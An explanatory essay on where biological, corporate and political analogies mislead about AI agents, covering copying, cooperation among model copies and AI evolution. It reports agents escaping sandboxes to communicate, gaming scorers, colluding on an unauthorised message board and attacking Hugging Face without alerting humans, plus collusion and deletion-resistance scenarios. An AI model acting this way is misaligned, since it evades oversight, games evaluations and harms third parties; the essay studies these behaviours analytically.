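# Where analogies with organisms, firms and states mislead about AI systems

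## Which conclusions about AI are borrowed from organisms, firms and states, and how can they be tested?

People who want AI systems to stay answerable, that is, open to inspection, correction and sanction by those they serve, often argue by analogy with animal bodies, companies and governments. All of these contain members that might act against the whole, and all have ways of dealing with them that work tolerably well. The argument is that something similar will work on AI agents, which are programs that run on a trained model and pursue a task over many steps, with tools and some form of memory. Such reasoning is sometimes sound, but it can mislead when the cause of the original result is missing from the AI system. For example, fear of dismissal keeps many employees honest, but an AI agent doesn't depend on a wage, so if it is honest, the reason must be different.

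One conclusion borrowed from organisms is that a large population can stop its own members from doing harm. An animal's immune system destroys many of the body's own cells that become harmful, and it does so without central direction. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons from this for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The lessons are spreading defences over many points, letting different kinds of defender cooperate, restraining defenders that attack healthy tissue, and repairing the damage afterwards. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) applies the same idea to engineering. It starts from the standard epidemiological model, which tracks how many individuals are susceptible, infected and recovered. It then adds a class of vaccinated agents and matches the model's terms to events in software. Waning immunity, for instance, corresponds to an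 agent losing its memory of an earlier attack.

One conclusion borrowed from firms is that pay and supervision align people who would otherwise serve themselves. Economists study the problem of aligning such people in principal-agent theory. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with systems of AI agents. In a company, the contract, the visibility of the task and the balance of risk and reward determine incentives, and directors oversee the work. In an agent system, a reward function replaces the contract, and whoever built the platform replaces the board. Xian and colleagues do not expect organisation theory to transfer unchanged, since agents have no bodies and no human upbringing, which is why they use "machine-compatible" in the title. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,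 also borrows from the workplace. It prefers to rely on its models' judgment rather than on rigid rules, reasoning that people trust experienced senior professionals in the same way.

The conclusion borrowed from states is that divided power restrains itself. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, appeal to the founders of the United States: "Power must check power". They imagine a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring algorithm, and a judicial-branch AI reviewing an executive-branch AI's risk assessments. *Governance by Design* (2026) specifies sixteen institutions for a worldwide society of agents, and reasons that agent societies need courts, schools and political bodies just as human societies do. That may be true, but courts do several things for people, and the comparison doesn't establish which of those things AI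 agents need or whether a court could do them for agents.

### Weights, instances and copies

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model text and tasks and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. When training ends, the weights are saved as a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run one copy of the model, or ten thousand at once, without using up or changing the file.

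An instance is a single running use of a model. It starts from the model's weights and its context, which is the text it is given, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Instances that run on the same weights are copies with the same skills and dispositions, but they may know nothing of each other's work. Few employees work as instances do. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that instances do not share memory, and that many exist only long enough to do a subtask and never learn how it fits into the larger job.

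*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates these terms with a hypothetical case. In 2030, a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to survey nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to find out who connected the home network to a defence contractor's. The case involves one set of Claude weights and eighteen Claude instances. Since an AI agent may be a single instance or a group working on one task, the Claudes count as one agent when fixing the connection, but as eighteen when investigators want to know which of them approved the route. The Qwen instances ended months before the investigation, but their weights are still stored in a file, and anyone who has it can start new instances with no memory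 of what happened.

### How AI agents differ from cells, employees and citizens in late 2026

Developers routinely copy a model exactly to serve it to millions of users. Running each copy takes compute, which remains scarce, and *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) bases its analysis on models being easy to copy but needing scarce compute to run. A second limit is that copying the weights copies the model's competence but not what a particular instance has learned while working. To duplicate an agent in the middle of a task, someone must also copy its context and notes. This is possible too, and Evans and colleagues describe agents that split, hand subtasks to the new versions and recombine the results.

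Developers also routinely modify their models directly by retraining them, whereas no employer can directly adjust an employee's motives. But retraining is imprecise. Anthropic reports, as its present understanding, that training in one narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model is trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. The model may generalise from this rule and come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. An overseer, meaning whoever checks an agent's work and can correct or stop it, therefore has a tool that managers of people lack, but cannot fully predict its effects.

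Merging can refer to models' weights or to agents' goals. Engineers merge weights by averaging the numbers in two trained models. The resulting model often keeps some of the skills of both if they descend from a common parent, but the method generally fails with unrelated models, so merging weights is a partial capacity. Merging goals would mean that two agents with different aims give them up for a joint one, which both then pursue. This is only an expectation. Dwarkesh's *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a central AI executive that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn, but the essay is openly speculative (Dwarkesh is "25% sure" of the general picture), and the copies mostly bring back knowledge. Arbel and colleagues list merging among the things AIs can do, but they don't measure it. They also give a reason to doubt that goals can be merged,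 which is that an AI's objectives come out of pretraining, reinforcement learning, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. It is hard to see how anyone would combine two goals that nobody can write down, or check afterwards that the combination was fair.

Copies of a model are not kin in the biologist's sense. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene, and it is 1 for clones and one half for full siblings. Copies of a model share every weight, which resembles a relatedness of 1, but relatedness matters in biology because natural selection acted on it over many generations, and an instance of a model has no genes or offspring.

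AI systems have no fixed lifespan. A model's weights can be kept indefinitely, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires. Instances of a model, however, often last only minutes. Arguments that assume a forty-year human career, with a reputation to build and a pension to lose, therefore fit neither the weights nor the instances.

The claims that AI systems are faster and more capable than the people overseeing them are partly true. Models read and write far faster than people, and many instances can work in parallel, but this doesn't shorten the time a task spends waiting for a laboratory or a customer. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited METR's measurement that AI systems could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and METR has since recorded longer ones. Systems that outperform their overseers in every part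 of the job are still only expected. Anthropic writes that the capabilities of what it is building "may come to rival or exceed our own".

### A test for borrowed conclusions

The seven differences are not yet a strong case against analogies with people or cells, because nothing connects any of them to a particular conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A source domain resembles a target domain in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features of the source that are not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target the neutral analogy. Between an employee and an AI agent, the positive analogy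 includes taking instructions and working unwatched, while the negative analogy includes the fact that an agent can be copied and an employee can't. Much of what we most want to know, such as whether an agent will respond to the prospect of losing resources as a person does, is neutral at best.

We can't judge an analogy by counting similarities for it and differences against it, because some similarities weaken the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so this extra similarity weakens the case for life on Mars today.

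Mary Hesse, who built on Keynes's terms in the 1960s, set two requirements for an argument from analogy. The features that the two domains share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over, and no essential property of the source may be part of the negative analogy. The encyclopedia's objection is that which properties are essential depends on what the argument is for. Paul Bartha's later account avoids this problem by starting with the connection inside the source domain, which he calls the prior association, and using it to decide which features matter. The argument then stands if there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and fails if there is a critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks the connection.

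Applied to AI, this comes to a short procedure. State the borrowed conclusion as a claim that could turn out false. Name the source mechanism, the causal process that makes it true of organisms, firms or states, and list the conditions this process needs. Then check each condition against AI agents as they are. A difference is critical if it removes one of the conditions. There are four possible verdicts:

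- **Survives.** The conditions hold for AI agents.
- **Survives only if the missing condition is built in.** Something the mechanism needs is absent, but designers, owners or lawmakers could supply it.
- **Fails.** A condition is absent and nothing replaces it. The analogy then lends the conclusion no support, though the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.
- **Reverses.** The difference makes the same arrangement push the other way.

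Naming the mechanism behind a borrowed conclusion takes most of the effort, and people who agree on the conclusion may disagree about the mechanism. In the familiar view of cancer, for example, a tumour consists of selfish cells, and the remedy is to find and destroy them. *Norms at a Price* (2026) takes up a different view, from the biologist Michael Levin, in which cancer cells are no more selfish than others but have lost much of their connection to the rest of the body. The paper applies this view to populations of AI agents, which observe one another less as their numbers grow, and predicts that norms will erode where agents interact most and observe one another least. Someone who accepts the familiar view will want better detection of bad agents, while someone who accepts Levin's will pay at least as much attention to the connections between ordinary agents.

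John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can certify an argument from analogy. He thinks its strength depends entirely on facts about the particular case. The procedure is compatible with most of this view, because it identifies which facts to look up. Where those facts are unknown, any judgment about the analogy has to stay provisional.

The argument that repeated dealings favour honesty applies only partly to AI systems. People who will deal with each other again have more reason to be truthful than strangers do, because one exposed lie makes the liar less trusted in every later dealing. This mechanism needs partners who remember the lie and attribute it to the right party. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues that honesty matters even more for its model than for a person, partly because Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually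 repeated game". Although an instance remembers nothing from one conversation to the next, the public remembers the lie and blames the model, so the reason for wanting honesty still applies, and more strongly. But an instance that ends in ten minutes won't face the later loss of trust that deters a person from lying, so training has to instil the disposition to be honest.

Sometimes the missing condition is a clear way to tell who is who. Arbel and colleagues observe that a sanction deters only if it falls on whoever misbehaved, and an AI's goals, unlike a person's, aren't tied to a single physical body. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, that would hold assets a court could reach. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* shows how many ways such rules could be designed. For example, someone might copy a provider of route-planning services that has already promised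 work to a customer. In an ordinary market, the copy is a new supplier with its own duties and earnings. Under a second set of rules, copying adds no participant, and the original owner licenses the skill to a temporary worker that has no account and disappears after the task. Under a third, the copy is a successor that inherits the promise but not the bank balance, and whichever member of the lineage does the work discharges the duty for all. The authors ran a small simulation with sixteen providers, sixteen exact copies and sixty-four tasks that competed for four compute slots. They claim only that all the schemes are coherent enough to run, but this modest result is useful because it means that copying alone doesn't determine what happens to an obligation.

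A mechanism can also work for a while and then fail. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) starts from the finding that human groups stay cooperative when members punish selfishness at their own expense, and puts AI agents with comparable principles into a stylised economy. When the population can drift from its starting principles, the results partly confirm the borrowed idea, but alignment later collapses. This is a model, not an observation of deployed systems, but it suggests adding how long a mechanism lasts to the list of conditions.

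### Losing a key expert

Managers know that the loss of one person can cripple a firm. Some expertise takes years to develop, much of it is tacit (its owner could not write it down if asked), and the only person who has it can leave. Xian and colleagues include this among the reasons why firms become less efficient as they grow, noting that good managers and unique talents "cannot be replicated".

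Conclusions that depend on expertise being slow to teach and lost with the expert do not hold for an AI system that can be copied. Dwarkesh contrasts human learning, in which people spend years or decades teaching what they know because brains can't be copied and pasted, with a firm that could run any number of equivalents of Google's best engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact. This contrast does not depend on the essay's larger forecast. It requires only exact copying, which is routine, and a model that is expert at something. If an instance crashes, the firm starts another with the same expertise.

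The conclusion that a firm is crippled when it loses its only expert fails at least for expertise in a model's weights, because weights can be copied. But what an instance learns during a long project is held in its context and notes, so a firm that doesn't save them can still lose a kind of expert. Many firms also rent their models and never hold the weights. If the developer withdraws the model, these firms lose every copy on the same day, which is much worse than a resignation. They are then crippled by their dependence on a supplier, which they can reduce with a contract or a second supplier rather than by training an apprentice, as they would to prepare for the loss of a human expert.

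The standard advice to managers, to spread key expertise as widely as possible, applies less well to AI than the conclusion it rests on. A human firm becomes safer with each additional person who learns what its expert knows. One or two backups are enough to protect against losing a model's weights, and each further copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. Dwarkesh expects models and data to become a firm's main protection against rivals, who could match its staff but couldn't obtain its model without theft. The advice therefore reverses for weights, which are safer in as few places as backup allows.

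### Differences that change nothing

It would be a mistake to reject the rest of management lore because one sensible piece of it fails for AI systems. According to the encyclopedia, some differences between the things being compared are irrelevant to a given conclusion, however striking they are.

Evans and colleagues count writing, law and bureaucracy among the inventions that let institutions coordinate for longer than any participant lives. They give the example of the Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. For written records to work this way, they must outlast the clerk, and a successor must be able to read them. AI agents have no kin, body or career, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those. It still applies when an instance forgets everything at the end of its task, since this is an extreme case of a clerk leaving.

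*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) provides some evidence from outside experiments. It examines about fifteen thousand edits that AI agents made to a few small German wikis between 24 May and 22 June 2026. Each agent was answering its own series of timed questions about public statistics on OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure, and each had discovered that it could edit the wikis from inside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The agents wrote to one another on the pages, and the paper calls this the first documented case of AI agents cooperating in the wild. ("Copying" in the title means imitation, as when people pick up a custom, not duplication of weights.) The shared page served the agents as a ledger serves an office, though nobody had designed the wikis for this use and nobody who was supposed to be overseeing the agents knew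 about it.

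## Do copies of one AI model cooperate as related organisms do?

Animals often help their relatives even when doing so leaves them worse off. Copies of an AI model resemble one another more closely than any two siblings do. Whether this is a reason to expect copies to help one another at least as readily depends on why animals help their relatives.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation of why relatives help each other. A gene that makes an animal help others can spread even if the animal has fewer offspring as a result, provided enough of the help goes to others that carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is relatedness, B is the number of offspring the recipient gains and C is the number the helper loses. Suppose the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three. For a full sibling, r is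 one half, so rB is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and selection favours helping. For a first cousin, r is one eighth, so rB is only 0.375, and selection works against helping. For a clone, r is 1, so selection favours any help that gives the recipient more offspring than the helper loses.

An animal's body is an extreme case of this. It grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are clones apart from mutations that arise as they divide. A liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm, which carry the same genes, so the cell gains no lasting advantage by outcompeting its neighbours. Starting each generation from one cell also limits the damage that mutants do. A selfish line of cells can spread within a body, as in cancer, but it normally dies with that body. Slime moulds lack this safeguard. Their cells live separately and gather when food runs out,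 then some form a stalk and die while others become spores. The gathered cells may come from different lineages, and some lineages contribute less than their share to the stalk. Insect colonies, whose members are usually not clones, rely partly on policing to limit selfish behaviour.

Copies of a model are as alike as the cells of a body, but they leave no offspring for selection to favour. Cooperation between related organisms depends on selection that weighs help by relatedness, and nothing in ordinary training replaces it. Training will strengthen a habit of helping copies if that habit earns better scores, but it would strengthen a habit of helping unrelated models for the same reason. The fact that copies are identical therefore does not imply that they will act as one body, though they may cooperate for other reasons.

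### "My score" and "this program works"

One such reason is that the copies want the same outcome. Having the same weights doesn't guarantee this, because a goal that contains the word "my" refers to something different for each instance. Similarly, two people who each want the last seat on a train are in conflict because the desire they share is to have the seat for themselves.

Suppose two copies, A and B, are writing separate programs, and each is trying to maximise its own score. Both need to test their programs on a machine that has one hour left. A copy has a 90% chance of passing with the hour and a 30% chance without it. If A gives the hour to B, A's chance drops by 60 percentage points and A gets nothing in return. B is in the same position, so both try to take the hour. Their relatedness, if we can call it that, is 1, but this makes no difference because A's goal gives no weight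 to B's score. A would keep the hour even if B stood to gain three times as much from it.

Now suppose that A and B are working on the same program and each has the goal that it works. A has found a likely fix, while B has only a guess. The program has a 90% chance of working if A uses the hour and a 50% chance if B does. Both copies prefer that A have the hour, although B will then have contributed nothing. They might still disagree, because they have read different files and B may overrate its guess. Evidence can settle that kind of disagreement, unlike the dispute over the two scores, where A and B may agree on every fact.

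Two unrelated models that both had the goal of making the program work would share the hour just as easily. Cooperation depends on whether an instance's goal is a state of the world or its own result, and this is hard to tell from outside. Instructions usually describe a state of the world, such as a repaired program, but reinforcement learning often scores each run separately, which could plausibly train a model to pursue a good result for its own run.

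### Selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Copies that care only about their own scores may still have a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3. Each player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing. A player that is sure the other will make the same choice can expect only one of those two results, and should prefer mutual cooperation.

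Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because my choice is evidence about yours, while causal decision theorists reject it because my choice doesn't cause yours. The dispute has had little practical importance for people, who rarely meet anyone who decides just as they do, but it matters more for AI agents that may run on the same model.

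*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) puts this reasoning in mathematical form. It defines b as the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other player will make the same change of strategy. With the payoffs above, suppose both players are cooperating and one considers defecting. It would save 1, but with probability b it would lose the 3 that it gets from the other. Defecting therefore leaves it worse off on average if 3b is greater than 1. This is Hamilton's inequality with similarity in place of relatedness, but this player cooperates because it expects the other to do the same, while Hamilton's helper may get nothing back. The argument applies only when both copies face the same choice, so it gives a selfish copy no reason to wreck its own run to rescue another that can do nothing for it.

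Kundu and colleagues also tested nine language models in a single round of the game. They told each model how similar the two players were, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and had it choose ten times at each level. When they left similarity out of the prompt, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they included it, six of the nine (versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven choices out of ten, and then fell back to none.

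The models' written reasoning contains little that looks like concern for relatives. Self-interest was important in every model's reasoning at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that the other player will reason the same way became more common as the stated similarity rose, peaking at 96% of reasoning traces. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends, and so defected even against a partner described as fully similar.

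These results don't yet show how copies behave. The prompts gave a similarity score and didn't say that the partner was a copy, although work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), which Kundu and colleagues cite, suggests that this matters less than one might think. When the prompt told agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion, cooperation depended on that expectation and not on whether the two ran on the same model. Some models also seem to cooperate too readily. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise. Cooperation was much harder to get with more than two players, a serious limitation for a theory about large groups of copies. However, Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, found more capable models more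 favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend holds, selfish copies may cooperate more as models improve.

### Which thing is the player?

So far each instance has counted as a separate player. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, questions this in *The Pando Problem*. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. Someone felling one tree will naturally think of it as an individual, since the others stay standing, but for other purposes the whole grove is one organism.

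Kulveit finds at least as many ways to draw the boundary of an AI. The individual might be a single conversation, a set of weights together with every instance that runs on them, or a model family, if the developer keeps the name and character much the same across updates. It might also be the character itself. One set of weights can support several characters, and Kulveit thinks a developer could probably recreate a given character on different weights with enough training examples. At the widest, all the current models might count as one loose collective, because similar training leads them to act alike without any plan to.

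The choice matters because game theory can't predict what the players will do until someone specifies who they are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence, with a point for every hit. The rules describe a contest between two players, but it's very hard to make the hands really fight, because the same brain controls both and knows too much about what each will do.

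Whether two copies that need the same hour of testing will compete also depends on what counts as a player. If each instance is a player with its own score, we should expect them to compete. If the set of weights is the player, the copies have no reason to compete, and the only decision is which copy gets the hour. If the player is a character, two copies whose prompts give them rival roles may compete, while two different models in the same role may not. Anyone who uses one copy to catch another cheating is relying on the instances being separate players, and also faces the risk of correlated errors.

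None of these boundaries is right for every purpose. The sensible choice is the one that best predicts what the agents do, and the behavior of a large group of them in the summer of 2026 allows a partial check.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Some had tasks that were impossible in the required way. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service, much as other OpenAI agents had done on the German wikis a few weeks before.

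The notes became a message board, and some of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate.

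METR attributes about 95% of the attackers to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 refers to a family of checkpoints of the internal model, which are versions saved at different stages of training, so even the 95% may not have had exactly the same weights. Agents on both models used the board and joined the attack, so cooperation can't have required identical weights.

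The agents organised themselves quickly. The agent that founded the board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder passed its notes to the newcomer so that the work could continue. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents set up mailboxes and agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

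Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This most resembles a cell dying for its body, but the agents' reasoning often shows that they thought they had little to lose. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them because of how they had seen the answer, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and, in at least one case, argued that an agent that had already spoiled its chances gave up nothing of value. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". In Hamilton's terms, they thought C was almost zero, so even slight concern for the others was enough. By contrast, an agent that still had hopes for its own score had invented a device to report on the scorer after its run ended, but removed it minutes before submitting its work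 because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit.

Agents also expressed mixed motives for joining the attack. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted a solution or records of other attempts, and only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the collective. METR noticed no free-riding in the agents' behaviour more generally, and agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. These findings should be treated with some caution, because METR's staff didn't have time to check the classifications in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the reading.

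Most of the other 500 or so probably stayed out of the attack because of timing. The board was in use for five days, and the attack took off only on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that METR counts as active on the board in that period, more than 90% quickly joined. Refusal on principle was rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Others knew that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and one explained that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. No agent alerted a human, and only a handful considered doing so.

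The agents cooperated a good deal, but they did not act as a single body. They ignored one another's holds and at times got in each other's way. On 13 July one of them posted under another's name by mistake. A scheme for signing messages soon followed, and at least nineteen agents adopted it, though a group with one mind would not need to prove who was speaking. Similarity did help the agents communicate. They immediately understood terse messages that should have been baffling, and METR suggests this was because the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, shared so much context.

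The cooperation most likely comes from training. OpenAI says it trained the internal model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration", among other things, and that it trains its leading models to exchange messages through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. Over one of the runs that produced the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

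Training can therefore favour helping copies. Here it rewarded collaboration, and the collaborators were often copies, so a developer who wants copies not to collude should look first at what the training rewards. But a habit of collaborating learned this way needn't be confined to copies, as the GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board suggest.

### If selection did act on copies

The argument from biology would be stronger if copied minds had to compete and the winners multiplied. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might happen to emulations, which are hypothetical software models of individual human brains. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

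Shulman begins with the benefits of being able to delete emulations freely. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. The employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the most productive and delete the others. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this treatment, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. Shulman suggests that some people might accept it even now, because they think they would survive in a copy or because, like some soldiers, they put a cause before their lives. Even an emulation with narrower concerns would have reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If A splits into B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served when B and C care equally about each other.

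Competition then spreads the willingness to die. Employers keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of running one. At that point a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that insist on their own survival can no longer pay for it. A government could forbid the practice, but its country would fall behind those that allowed it and might lose a war to them. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies. He concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some form of global governance controlled the competition.

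The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take more effort to maintain than Shulman assumes and achieve less. Living things and human organisations can share values within a brain or a small team, but do much worse across a species or a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values can change, and finding and correcting the changes may take a lot of effort. Shulman would prevent this by replacing each copy with a fresh one before its values have time to change. Hanson objects that the group would then innovate less, since there may be no easy way to merge what copies have learned in different jobs into one mind.

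Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains without any special loyalty. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy will run only while it earns enough to cover its costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies would cost little more. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers. He expects this to make organisations somewhat larger, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

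Neither side of this debate carries over unchanged to language models. People already start instances from a saved state and end them when the job is done, without asking for consent. A model willing to be replaced would be no more productive than an unwilling one, unless the unwilling one did something to keep itself running. Without a difference in productivity, the competition Shulman describes would favour neither. Hanson's worry about drifting values matters little for instances that last a few minutes, since they start out identical and have little time to change. It matters more for agents that run for weeks and build up memories, which are also the agents an owner would be most reluctant to delete. If owners keep and copy the most successful of these agents, that would be a kind of selection, but it would favour whatever gets an agent copied, which need not be loyalty to the other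 copies.

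## Do AI systems evolve as living things do, and can they be policed as cells and insects are?

Biologists know a good deal about where selection can lead, including how things that once competed came to be parts of a single body.

Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit and reproduce only through it. Genes came together in chromosomes, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes two main forms. In a fraternal transition, relatives join, as when cells that descend from one cell stay together as a body. Their interests conflict little, but they need a way to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition, unlike partners join. The complex cells of animals and plants began as a partnership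 between two different microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Such partners start with separate interests and become one individual only when they reproduce together.

Copies that run on the same weights look like candidates for a fraternal transition, and a person and the AI system they rely on look like candidates for an egalitarian one, but neither group reproduces as a unit today. Even after a transition is complete, conflict among the parts continues. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a simulation of the earliest cells, which carried short genetic sequences. When the sequences could replicate without limit, they used up the resources their cells needed to divide, and those cells died out even if some of the sequences were useful. When the sequences replicated once per cell division, cells with useful sequences outcompeted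 cells that carried no sequences, and the parasitic sequences disappeared.

### How bodies and colonies suppress cheating

Animal bodies have several defences against cells that multiply when they shouldn't. Most human cells can divide only a limited number of times, because the protective ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division. A cell with seriously damaged DNA often stops dividing or kills itself. If it does neither, immune cells may recognise abnormal proteins on its surface and destroy it.

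Honeybee workers police one another. They can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs and leave the queen's alone. Because a queen mates with many males, most workers in a hive are half-sisters, and a worker is twice as closely related to a son of the queen (a relatedness of one quarter) as to a son of a half-sister (one eighth). Workers that eat their half-sisters' eggs therefore get more of their genes into the next generation.

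In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee, to see whether relatedness or policing better predicts how many workers refrain from laying eggs. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in the species where policing destroyed more of those eggs. These species tended to have lower relatedness, the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness were the main cause of restraint. Workers refrained more when they were more closely related only in colonies that had lost their queen, where there is little policing. Ten species is a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that copies of an AI system will behave well simply because they are identical.

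The result also suggests how restraint can arise without goodwill. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten does better by helping to raise the queen's offspring, so selection favours workers that don't try to lay. Training could have a similar effect on AI agents if cheating never earned a reward.

### Are people still doing the selecting?

Evolution by natural selection needs reproduction, heredity, variation, and some variants that reproduce more than others. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon meet all these conditions. Szathmáry is a biologist who co-developed the theory of major transitions in evolution. Parts of the process already exist. People copy agents, the copies inherit prompts and stored notes, people and models rewrite these, and the versions that work best get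 copied again.

Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success is whatever leads to more copies and human control erodes. Their examples of an ecosystem scenario include Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites, though nobody had designed either.

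They think some current methods are moving AI towards the ecosystem scenario, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagreed in a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which condenses a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has descendants mainly by doing well on two sets of coding problems that people chose. That makes the process a form of breeding, however inventive the variations are.

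Müller and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that when anyone can download and modify a model, no single breeder is in charge, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, and that a criminal who breeds an AI system for hacking is still a breeder. He is right that the harm would then come from a human purpose, but a regulator would still have to control all the breeders at once.

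They also disagree about whether breeding keeps AI systems controllable. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and coat colour, which didn't make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people their advantage over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves, while an AI agent can write software and use the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July relied on persistence and teamwork, which OpenAI had deliberately trained them for, so a developer can lose control of a system because of the traits it selected for.

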